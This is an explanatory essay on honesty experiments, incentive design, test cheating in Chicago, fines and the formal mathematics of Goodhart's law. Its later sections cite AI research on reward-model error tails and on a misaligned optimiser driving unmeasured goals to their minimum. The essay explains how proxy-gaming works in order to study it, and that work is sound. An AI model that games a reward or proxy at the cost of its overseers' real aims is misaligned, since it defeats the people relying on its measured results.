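- An honest student has a one in six chance of rolling the worthless 6. If everyone who reported it was honest, the share of honest students was 6 × 6.4 = 39 per cent. This is an upper estimate, because someone might have reported the 6 falsely to look good.
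- A student who always claims the maximum will report a 5 whatever she rolls. The excess of fives over one in six was about 18 points, and it came only from students who had rolled something else, so the share who lied as much as they could was at most 18 × 6/5, or 22 per cent.

If people cared only about money, everyone would have claimed 5 francs. But 27 per cent of students reported a 4, far more often than chance would produce, which means that some who had rolled a lower number claimed 4 francs when they could have claimed 5. The experimenters think these students wanted to disguise the lie, perhaps even from themselves. Other newcomers who were asked to guess the results expected only 17 per cent to report a 4 but 28 per cent to report a 5, so a 4 would have looked more innocent.

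Modesty can explain only a small part of the students' restraint. In a control experiment, 34 people chose a payment between 0 and 5 francs with no die and no rule to break, and 85 per cent took all 5. It also did not seem to matter much whether the experimenter could learn what a particular student had claimed. In another version, the students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and either left the rest on their desks or dropped it anonymously in a box by the door. Those who used the box claimed the maximum slightly more often (33 per cent against 29), but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

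A later experiment checked the estimate more directly. Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes how Spanish psychologists had 172 volunteers roll a virtual die on a website that secretly recorded every roll. About 60 per cent were not fully honest, which is close to what the Zurich figures imply. Some reported a different number from the one they rolled, and others cheated in other ways.

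### Ninety studies

Many researchers have repeated the die-roll experiment or run versions with coins or numbered chips. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines 90 such studies, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. About half were students, and the rest included bankers, children and nuns.

To compare the studies, Abeler and colleagues put the reports on a common scale, on which a group scores 0 if it earns what honest people would earn on average and 1 if everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234. If an experiment pays up to $1 and honest people would average 50 cents, a score of 0.234 means people took home about 62 cents and gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The same average could come from many people lying a little or a few lying a lot, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of them were honest.

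Larger sums hardly changed the result, even though the maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50. The effect of practice is less clear. In Zurich, 111 students happened to take part twice, and the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 to 77 per cent. Across the 90 studies, though, people who reported repeatedly tended to claim less.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out why people hold back from lying. In one, people drew a chip from an envelope and earned £4 or £10 depending on the number they reported. In one group, 90 per cent of the chips were worth £4, compared with 40 per cent in the other. The experimenters made the second group larger so that about 131 people in each group should have drawn a £4 chip. In the first group 80 people reported one, compared with 43 in the second. If nobody lied to earn less, about 39 per cent of the people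 who drew a £4 chip lied in the first group and 67 per cent in the second.

Lying earned people the same £6 in both groups, and nobody could prove that they had lied. But someone who claims to have drawn a £10 chip is more likely to look like a liar when those chips are rare than when they are common. People seem to have lied more when lying was less likely to damage their reputation. In another experiment, they lied less when a computer recorded the true draw, even though the experimenters had arranged the payments so that they could not link a lie to a name. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest, and that neither motive alone explains the results.

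Because of the second motive, these experiments do not quite show what people do when nobody is watching. The participants knew that researchers would study their answers, even if only as a group, and may have wanted to make a decent impression. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi mention a field study that comes closer to real privacy, in which researchers sold newspapers from an open box with a slot for the money. More than 30 per cent of customers paid something, but on average people paid only a third of the price. Still, there is some reason to take the laboratory results seriously, since Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reports in these experiments correlated with how much they cheated elsewhere.

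### What Danish taxpayers declared

Much more money is at stake in taxes, and people have to decide each year what to report. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves a letter warning that it might audit them.

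In Denmark, employers report wages to the tax authority and banks report interest, so an employee who understates her salary contradicts a figure the authority already has. Nobody reports a plumber's weekend cash earnings unless he does. According to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, people evaded tax on 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the kinds of income that somebody else also reported, and on around 40 per cent of income that only the taxpayer reported.

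Employers and other third parties report most Danish income to the tax authority, so the overall rate of evasion was low. The study's summary attributes this more to a system that makes cheating difficult than to moral reluctance to cheat. Accurate salary figures are therefore very weak evidence of whether the same people would report cash income honestly.

The comparison does not prove this on its own, because people with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways, and tax rules for small businesses are complicated enough to cause honest mistakes. The letters are better evidence because the authority chose the recipients at random, so they were no more honest by nature than people who didn't get one. The letters only gave them a reason to expect an audit. Recipients declared more self-reported income than non-recipients, but the letters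 made no difference to income that third parties had already reported.

### Two kinds of evidence

Many people seem to care about honesty but weigh it against other things. That could explain both why some people in Zurich didn't claim 5 francs, even though they could have done so whatever they rolled, and why some taxpayers changed their returns because of a letter.

How honestly people act when nobody is watching depends on the situation. In a die-roll experiment, the question has one true answer, so anyone who lies knows she is lying, whereas a taxpayer can tell himself that a dinner was more or less a business dinner. Abeler and colleagues found that raising the stakes to $50 made little difference, but people might act differently for $5,000, and few researchers could afford to test that.

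A tired nurse with eight patients may forget to wash her hands, and seeing an inspector by the door reminds her. The difference between handwashing rates under open and secret observation is therefore a poor measure of dishonesty. It still matters for patients, who are just as likely to catch an infection if the nurse forgot to wash her hands as if she didn't bother.

### Why this does not tell us about one person

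Suppose a firm wants to know whether a particular employee would be honest if she had sole control of its accounts. The averages give it a starting point, just as the share of padders in a firm does before anyone looks at the records, but they leave most of the question open. They do rule out the assumptions that everybody cheats when it is safe and that people's conduct when watched is typical of them.

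A die-roll experiment estimates the share of liars in a group by making it impossible to identify them. About 17 per cent of the Zurich students must have rolled a 5, the highest-paying number, and 35 per cent reported one, so nearly half of those who reported a 5 were probably telling the truth. But by the estimate above, fewer than one in five of that whole group would also have reported a 6, which paid nothing, if they had rolled it. The rest of the truthful ones happened to roll the number they would have claimed anyway, and their answers don't distinguish them from everyone else who reported a 5.

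The students who took part twice show how loosely one choice predicts another. Of those who claimed 3 francs or less the first time, 66 per cent claimed 4 or 5 the second time. Of those who claimed 4 or 5 the first time, 88 per cent did so again. Honest reports would have produced about 33 per cent in both groups. The first claim was some guide to the second, but many of the students who had looked honest at first clearly lied a few months or years later, in the same room and for the same few francs.

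The hospital figures have a similar limit, because Wu and colleagues matched occasions rather than individual nurses. Nurses cleaned their hands 84 per cent of the time under open observation and 54 per cent under secret observation. This could mean that every nurse is less careful when she thinks nobody is looking. It could also mean that just over half of them always clean their hands, nearly a third do so only when they know they are being watched, and the rest never do. The difference matters to patients, but both patterns would produce the same averages. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to observe the same nurses in secret many times.

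## What happens when people are rewarded or punished by the measure?

Nurses cleaned their hands more often in front of an observer even though nobody paid them to. Many institutions go further and tie pay, promotion or punishment to what they can observe. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collected cases in which this had gone wrong. Universities, for example, hoped that professors would teach well but promoted them for their publications.

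Kerr also describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay claims accurately and judged their accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they received too little money but mostly kept quiet when they received too much. Staff could therefore keep a good record by overpaying, so they learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

This could happen without anyone at the insurance company being dishonest. Kerr thought people find out what their organisation rewards and then do it, and he advised managers to check what they were actually rewarding before they blamed their staff. He attributed much of the problem to a fondness for objective criteria and visible behaviour. He also mentioned hypocrisy, since some managers who say they hope for one behaviour are happy with the one they reward.

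In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. For instance, a university that needs both research and teaching could still get some of each by paying only for research, if most professors care about their students anyway. Whether this works depends on how much unrewarded work people do and how far the reward draws them away from it.

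### Ten hours, two kinds of work

Suppose an accountant has ten hours to spend on a client's accounts. She spends *m* hours entering figures, which her employer can measure by counting finished pages, and *u* hours checking them, which nobody measures. The client can't use accounts that are empty or full of mistakes, so let their value to him be *m* × *u*.

If she splits her time evenly, the client gets 5 × 5 = 25. If she spends nine hours entering figures and one hour checking them, he gets 9. Once her employer starts paying her by the page, every hour she moves from checking to entering earns her more, so if she cares only about the money, she will end up with *m* = 10 and *u* = 0. Her measured output is then double what it was with an even split, but the accounts are worth nothing. They are still worth nothing if she works 14 hours to earn more, because 14 × 0 = 0.

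The damage is easy to miss at first. If she moves only one hour, her output rises by a fifth, while the value to the client falls from 25 to 24. An employer who tried a small bonus for a month might well conclude it had worked.

The result also depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If the value were *m* + *u*, an hour of entering figures would be worth as much as an hour of checking, whatever else she did. A bonus that got her to work 14 hours would then raise the value from 10 to 14, even though she had stopped checking.

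### When a fixed wage is best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a general model of this problem. An agent, such as the accountant, decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Her employer cannot see the effort but measures some of the results, and pays her a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured result.

Economists already had one argument for keeping bonuses small. If the measure depends partly on luck, a large bonus makes an employee's income risky, and she will want more pay to accept that risk. But this did not seem enough to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that a bonus also draws the employee's attention toward the task it rewards, so the right bonus for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the others.

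The simplest case has one task that the employer can measure perfectly and one that he can't measure at all. When the agent does some of both, the best bonus for a unit of measured effort is

bonus = *V*ₘ − *s* × *V*ᵤ

Here *V*ₘ is the value of a little more measured effort, *V*ᵤ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and *s* is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The employer should pay her what the measured work is worth, less the value of what she stops doing. (If the measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the bonus will generally be smaller still.)

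In the accountant's case, each extra hour of entering figures takes an hour away from checking, so *s* = 1. When she splits her time evenly, an hour of either task is worth 5, so the best bonus is 5 − 5 = 0. If half of each extra hour came out of her spare time, *s* would be ½, and with the same values the bonus should be 2.5. If entering figures made checking easier, *s* would be negative, and the employer should pay her more than the measured work is worth.

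Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrated their model with the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents said this would make teachers neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, and that a fixed wage would be better. Supporters said teachers would work harder. In the model, either side can be right, depending on how much the neglected work is worth and how much of it the bonus displaces.

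For work that is worthless without the unmeasured part, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus at all, even if the agent does not mind risk. Their example was a builder remodelling someone's home. The owner can easily tell whether he finishes on time, but not whether he has paid enough attention to detail. They suggest that this is why such contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify the quality and check it. (They admit that there is another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing the design.)

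This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. In the model, the agent will work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she follows her employer's instructions. If the accountant did nothing unless paid by the page, a fixed wage would also give the client 0. The case for weak incentives is therefore strongest where people already care about doing the job properly, or at least don't object to it.

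Besides cutting the bonus, the employer could give the two tasks to different people, paying one by the page and the other a fixed wage to check the figures. He could also let the agent own whatever she might otherwise neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee loses money herself if she lets the restaurant run down, so she can have a strong incentive to sell without neglecting it. The difference fits the model, although other theories might explain it too.

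### Penalties and the chance of paying them

An institution can also punish people when the measure looks bad. The standard economic account of punishment comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than if they spent their time and money on something else. This expectation depends on the gain, the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. He thought economists could explain crime this way without assuming that criminals' basic motives differ from other people's, though he allowed that some people are more willing than others to break the law.

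Suppose a false expense claim brings in £40 and has a 4 per cent chance of discovery. Someone who doesn't care about risk in itself expects to gain by cheating if the penalty is below £1,000, because 0.04 × £1,000 = £40. Only the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty matters to such people, so the firm could halve its audits and double the penalty from £1,000 to £2,000 without changing which of them cheat.

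Becker noticed that this makes severe punishment look like a bargain. Police and courts cost money, while a higher fine costs almost nothing to impose. If all offenders were neutral about risk, society would do best to catch hardly anyone and punish those few very heavily. He suggested that this might help to explain the harsh sentences and low conviction rates of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England. (He was not trying to abolish crime. Past a certain point, he argued, preventing another offence costs more than the offence does.)

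Offenders seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that a higher chance of conviction reduced offences more than a proportionally higher punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks. People may instead give little thought to a remote penalty, which fits a finding from psychology that punishment works best when it is certain and immediate.

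The firm's cheaper policy would also flatter its disciplinary files, since auditors who check half as many claims find half as many false ones.

### Paying to stay hidden

Offenders can change their chance of getting caught, which Becker's calculation treats as something the authorities choose. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) models offenders who can spend money or effort to make discovery less likely. A higher penalty gives people more reason to obey the rule, but it also gives those who still break it more reason to hide what they are doing.

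Suppose an employee who cheats can pay £15 for a forged receipt that cuts her chance of being caught from 4 to 2 per cent. When the penalty is £500, the receipt saves her 2 per cent of £500, or £10, on average, so she doesn't buy it. When the penalty is £1,000, it saves her £20 on average, so anyone who still cheats will buy one.

Suppose 100 employees can each gain £30 from a false claim and another 100 can each gain £50. At the old penalty, the expected cost of cheating was £20, so all 200 cheated, and auditors caught about 8 of them. At the new penalty, the cheapest way to cheat costs £35 (£20 in expected penalty and £15 for the forgery). The first 100 stop, and the other 100 keep making false claims with better receipts. Auditors now catch about 2, so discoveries have fallen by three-quarters although false claims have fallen by only half.

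With other figures, everybody would forge receipts, or everybody would stop making false claims. In either case, the firm would discover fewer false claims. To tell which had happened, it would have to check some claims in a way that works even if the receipt is forged, such as asking the restaurants.

Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not always best, because people waste resources on avoiding it. Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that punishing concealment as well, as the law does with perjury and obstruction of justice, has mixed effects, because offenders hide less but take more trouble over hiding whatever they still hide. He prefers rules of evidence and investigation that make concealment less worthwhile. If the firm got its figures straight from the card company, as the Danish tax authority gets wages from employers, forging a receipt would gain an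 employee very little.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Schools are a good test of these ideas because American states began attaching large rewards and penalties to exam results. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, teachers in Californian schools with large gains could earn up to $25,000 extra, while some other states made whole school staffs reapply for their jobs after years of terrible results. Most critics worried that teachers would drill pupils for the test, but the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt wondered whether some teachers were changing pupils' answers.

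Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched test results from Chicago's public schools for two signs of cheating by teachers. One was an unexpected jump in a class's scores, especially if the gain disappeared the next year. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils getting the same hard questions right after missing easy ones. This can happen when a teacher in a hurry fills in the same run of correct answers on sheet after sheet. Either sign alone could have an innocent explanation, such as an excellent teacher or a class that learned the same topic well, but it is much harder to explain both at once.

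Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because changing only a few scattered answers would leave little trace. Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored below a cut-off, and putting schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached national norms in reading. Jacob and Levitt warn that such sharp cut-offs are especially likely to encourage cheating. If a school is two pupils short of the line, a few altered answers can keep it off probation.

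A statistical method for detecting cheating also needs checking, since it might be flagging good teachers. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes one such check, in which the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision in spring 2002. Classes the method had flagged as likely cases of cheating did much worse on the retest. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did classes chosen at random.

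The retest therefore supports most of the scores. Suppose 5 per cent of classes cheat, and cheating adds a full year's progress to each class's scores. The city's average rises by only a twentieth of a year, so someone could ignore the cheating and still judge fairly accurately whether Chicago's pupils were improving.

But cheating is a bigger problem for someone who wants to reward the best teachers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes cheat and all of them show huge gains, as do one in twenty of the 950 honest classes, or about 48. If the city gives a prize to every class with a huge gain, about half the prizes will go to cheats, although 95 per cent of classes are honest.

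### A fine for late parents

In Chicago the reward made the measure less accurate. A penalty can also backfire when the measure is accurate and there is nothing to hide. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) showed this at ten private childcare centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but parents sometimes came late, and a teacher had to stay with their children. The contract set no consequence for lateness.

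The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. After 12 weeks the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason, and the researchers counted for another four weeks.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, fine begins | Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
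|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the six centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after the fine ended. It rose at all six, and no other centre had nearly as large an increase. On Becker's account, a new penalty should have reduced lateness, all else being equal.

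Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine changed what parents believed would happen if they were late too often. Before the fine, for all a parent knew, the manager might ask her to take her child elsewhere. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst she had to fear. This would explain why lateness rose over several weeks, as parents tested how the centre would react. It would also explain why lateness didn't fall after the fine ended, since ending it gave parents no reason to expect anything worse.

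The paper's title suggests another explanation. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting may have started to think of the extra time as something they were buying, although the teachers who stayed late received none of the money. The fine was low, about the cost of half an hour with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Holmes's bad man would miss the difference between a fine and a fee, but it seems to have affected what ordinary parents did.

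The experiment was well designed but small, and all the centres were in one part of one city. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine would have this effect. They think that probably nobody would come late if the fine were very large.

### What later studies found

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to reproduce the result with surveys. They described the situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. People said they would be late less often when there was a fine. There was very little sign that the fine weakened their social reasons for being on time, and when it ended, their answers went back to what they had been before.

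This is some evidence against a general rule that fines encourage lateness, but it is weak evidence about the parents in Haifa. People answering a survey have no child waiting and no meeting running over, and they may say what they think a sensible person would do. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a survey is not a field experiment and call for more research on when the effect occurs.

A real fine reduced late pickups in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that the town began to penalise late parents in January 2013. Late pickups fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 per cent.

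They give three reasons for the difference from Haifa:

- The town consulted the people affected, including parents, before it introduced the penalty.
- It explained the penalty by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and said less about the cost.
- The penalty rose with the parents' income and with how late they were, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

These reasons fit the two explanations of the Haifa result quite well. Parents who might lose their child's place could not assume a fine was the worst that could happen. Parents who had heard about the staff's evenings would find it harder to think of the fine as the price of a service. But all three features began at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered. The figures also compare one year with the next in a single town, and something else may have changed in between.

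Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières to begin with. Deschamps and Pénin estimate that parents came late for about 0.6 per cent of pickups. The initial rate at the six centres in Haifa was about 5 per cent, counting one pickup per child per day. The French town was trying to deter a few persistent offenders whom most other parents already disapproved of, and a fine may do that more easily.

### When measurement works

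Many firms pay by results and benefit from it. These cases do not show that rewarding people by a measure usually backfires, because Kerr was looking for failures, and failures make better stories than successes.

In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, an American company that replaces broken car windscreens, switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windscreen fitted, with a guaranteed minimum. The economist Edward Lazear studied about 3,000 of its workers over 19 months and reported in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) that output per worker rose by 44 per cent and that profits also rose.

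Safelite's count of windscreens installed covered most of what the company wanted, leaving out only whether they were fitted properly. The model of the accountant suggests that installers would therefore rush the work. Safelite could penalise careless work without watching them, because a badly fitted windscreen soon leaks or cracks, the customer complains, and the company's records show who fitted it. Safelite made that installer replace the windscreen in his own time and pay for the glass.

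An accountant's client may not discover an unchecked figure for years, and a pupil who never learned to enjoy reading will not come back to complain to the school. The Chicago teachers also handled the answer sheets used to judge their performance, whereas a Safelite installer could not easily fake a windscreen replacement. If Safelite had let its workers report their own totals and had ignored complaints, it might have ended up with far more reported replacements and poorer installations.

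Only about half of the 44 per cent came from the same people working faster. Most of the rest came from the new pay attracting and keeping fast installers. This was good for Safelite because speed on its measure reflected real ability. If cheating had been the easiest way to get a high count, the same bonus would have attracted and kept people who were good at cheating.

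## When does pushing on a proxy make things worse?

Safelite got more good work by paying its installers per windscreen, but when Chicago put schools on probation for low test scores, some answer sheets were altered. Researchers in statistics, computer science and philosophy have tried to give a general account of when pushing on a proxy backfires.

Pushing on a proxy can "backfire" in several senses. A firm that promotes the employee with the best record may find that he is less honest than the record suggested. It might also have done better with a less strict rule, such as choosing from the tenth of its staff with the best records, or even by ignoring the records and choosing at random. Proof that the employee will be less honest than his record suggests does not show that the firm should have chosen at random.

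### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four types, according to what breaks the link between the proxy and the target. These types often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. A firm that promotes people with the highest integrity ratings selects for integrity, but also for having a manager who rates generously. This happens even if nobody changes their behaviour, and Manheim and Garrabrant think no imperfect measure can avoid it.

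Extremal failure happens when a firm looks for proxy values far outside the range anyone has tested. Among ordinary surgeons, a lower death rate may well go with more careful work. But a hospital that searches the whole country for the lowest rate may find a surgeon who operates only on healthy young people. The proxy fails at the extreme either because the rule that worked for ordinary surgeons was too simple or because a different process produces the figures there.

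In causal failure, people break the link between a proxy and the conduct it tracks by acting on the proxy. Perhaps honest employees tend to file their expense claims promptly because they have nothing to invent. If the firm buys software that files everyone's claims the same evening, all its staff will file promptly, but none of them will be more honest. Manheim and Garrabrant give the milder case of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils' marks on two tests will then probably agree less closely, because she has reduced the differences in test-taking skill that helped the same pupils do well on both.

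Adversarial failure requires another person with their own goals. An embezzler who learns that the firm chooses its treasurer by clean records has a reason to keep his record clean for ten years. A reward can also create such people. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. If a factory pays workers for each hazard they fix, some might leave tools on the stairs so that they can be paid for removing them.

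These distinctions matter in practice. If a firm keeps its selection rule secret, an embezzler has less information to exploit, but its managers' ratings will be just as noisy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, cites the same classification and points out that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that pushing harder on a proxy does not always make the target worse.

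### Why the best scorers disappoint

Noise is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose each employee's score is the true quality of her work plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1.

Now take an employee who scores 3. Her quality and her error add up to 3, and since both come from the same distribution, neither is likely to make up more of the total than the other. Her expected quality is therefore 1.5. For other amounts of noise, the formula is

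expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)],

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had three times the variance of quality, a score of 3 would imply an expected quality of only 0.75.

A firm that takes the score of 3 at face value will be disappointed, but it should still prefer that employee to one who scores 2, whose expected quality is 1. With equal variances, the top 10 per cent of scorers have an average quality of about 1.24, and the top 1 per cent about 1.88. Stricter selection therefore still raises average quality, though noise reduces the benefit. If the firm could select on quality directly, the top 1 per cent would average 2.67.

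The people managers promote may nearly always turn out worse than their scores because the scores overstated how good those people were to begin with. Managers can easily misread this as evidence that promotion makes people lazy.

The score also becomes worse at telling the best people apart. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across the whole firm but 0.31 among those who score above 3, because most of the differences between their scores are due to luck. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this the "benign" case. As the cut-off rises, the correlation among those above it falls towards zero while their expected quality keeps rising. Strathern's sentence is true of this firm, since its measure has stopped being a good measure of the people it selects, but the firm still has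 good reason to use it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider errors that depend on quality, as they would if weak employees tended to have managers who rate generously. They prove that with normal distributions, stricter selection still raises expected quality as long as quality varies more than the errors do. If the errors vary much more than quality, and weak employees get most of the errors that raise scores, weaker employees could tend to score higher, which would make the score a bad proxy even before the firm put any pressure on it.

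### When the highest scores are mistakes

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. An error above 6 standard deviations is more than a million times less common than one above 3. Some quantities, such as wealth, have heavy tails, meaning that huge values turn up much more often than they would under a bell curve. Under one typical power law, errors twice as large are only eight times rarer, whatever size you start from.

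El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of strong selection can depend on how often the proxy has very large errors compared with how often the target has very large values. If a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from huge quality, strict selection mostly picks cases with large errors.

For example, a firm has 10,000 employees whose care at work is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its computer scores everyone's care correctly, except for ten people chosen at random who get 1,000 points because of a fault.

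| Employees selected, from the highest score down | Their average care |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 |
| 300 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 |

The score is almost perfect, and selecting by it works very well up to a point. But a firm that wants only ten people will get the ten who rank highest because of the fault, and will do no better than if it had chosen at random.

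Choosing the top scorers would not have done worse than drawing names from a hat. If errors in the score are independent of care, a more careful employee always has at least as good a chance of passing any cut-off as a less careful one, so those who pass cannot be less careful on average than the whole staff. Selection by score does worse than chance only if the errors favour less careful employees. For example, if the top ten had got their scores by tampering with the computer and took no care at all, their average level of care would be 0.

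El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several pairs of distributions for the target and the error:

- Optimisation stays useful if both follow bell curves. The expected target keeps rising, although the correlation among the top scorers slowly fades.
- It becomes useless if the target has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a bell curve's but lighter than a power law's. The expected target rises and then levels off. Being stricter gains nothing, but it does no harm.
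- It does harm, compared with stopping sooner, if the target has a maximum and the errors follow a power law. The expected target rises and then falls back to where it would have been without any selection, as in the table.

When target and error both follow power laws, the proxy is an excellent guide even among the very highest scorers if the target has the heavier tail. If the error has the heavier tail, higher scores among those people eventually go with lower target values.

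When the target is bounded and the errors follow a power law, a rough rule limits how strictly one can safely select on a proxy. If the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9, one should select no more strictly than the top 49 per cent. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of conduct come close to that.

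But the rule applies only to that case. In one example where both target and errors follow power laws, the trouble starts only at about the top one in four million, whereas applying the rule would give a point near the top one in 256. To use the results, one therefore has to know how the errors are distributed, especially the rarest ones, which are the hardest to study.

In all these cases the errors are independent of the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case where the errors depend on the target, and the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. The expected target then falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the errors average zero and are equally variable at every level of the target.

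Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors come with low values of the target. Strict selection on the proxy drives the target towards zero, its lowest possible value. Oddly, this happens faster when the errors have a lighter tail. With a power law of exponent 3, doubling the cut-off divides the expected target by four, and with exponent 5 it divides it by sixteen. This is because, in their set-up, a lighter tail means that a large error is possible only if the target is very low. The harm therefore depends on whose scores the errors inflate as well as how large the errors get. If people can inflate their own scores, the most inflated may well belong to those with the most to hide.

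Some proxies for good conduct have a limit, and so no long tail of extreme scores. Nobody can score above 100 per cent on an ethics quiz or have fewer than zero offences on file. When much of the staff already has the best possible record, the firm cannot use that proxy to select more strictly. It then faces the earlier question of how many cheats also have clean records.

Little evidence exists on how common heavy-tailed errors are in proxies without a ceiling. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of some computer models that score AI systems' answers, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that heavy tails are common in many real-world applications, so future scoring methods may have heavy-tailed errors.

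### What happens to the things nobody measures

Some proxies go wrong because they leave things out, as when an expense audit checks the sums but not whether the trip was necessary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The paper is about a designer who gives a machine an incomplete goal, but the mathematics applies equally well to a manager and her staff.

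In the model, the state of the world consists of several features, and the person in charge wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The proxy rewards some features and leaves out the rest. An agent keeps changing the world in any way that raises the proxy, until the proxy can go no higher.

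Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that the process has settled and that some omitted feature is still above its minimum.
2. The agent could lower that feature slightly, which would free some resources.
3. It could spend those resources on a feature that the proxy rewards, and the proxy would rise.
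4. So the proxy had not reached its highest value, and the process had not settled after all.

The agent only has to be indifferent to the omitted features for this to happen, as long as each of them uses up resources that the agent could use elsewhere. That condition matters because if being polite to patients takes a nurse no time or effort, a hospital that rewards her for speed gives her no reason to be rude. The theorem applies to conduct that takes time, effort or other resources, as careful checking and honest reporting usually do.

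Their example is a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement quality.

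Suppose the site starts with 1 for each of the two measured features and 7 for each of the two others, a total of 16, and no feature can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards the measured features, it may pass through a state with 5 of everything, a total of 20, which is the best possible. The proxy keeps rising past that point, so the system continues until it has about 7.07 for each measured feature and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. The designers' figures rise throughout, but the site improves at first and then ends up worse than it started.

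### Does a minimum mean harm?

An omitted feature at its minimum sounds bad, but it may not be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the omitted feature is the number of paper forms that staff fill in, most people would be glad to see it reach zero. (The model, strictly, would not count paper forms, since the person in charge is supposed to want more of every feature. But she may want more of one so little that giving it all up is worth it.)

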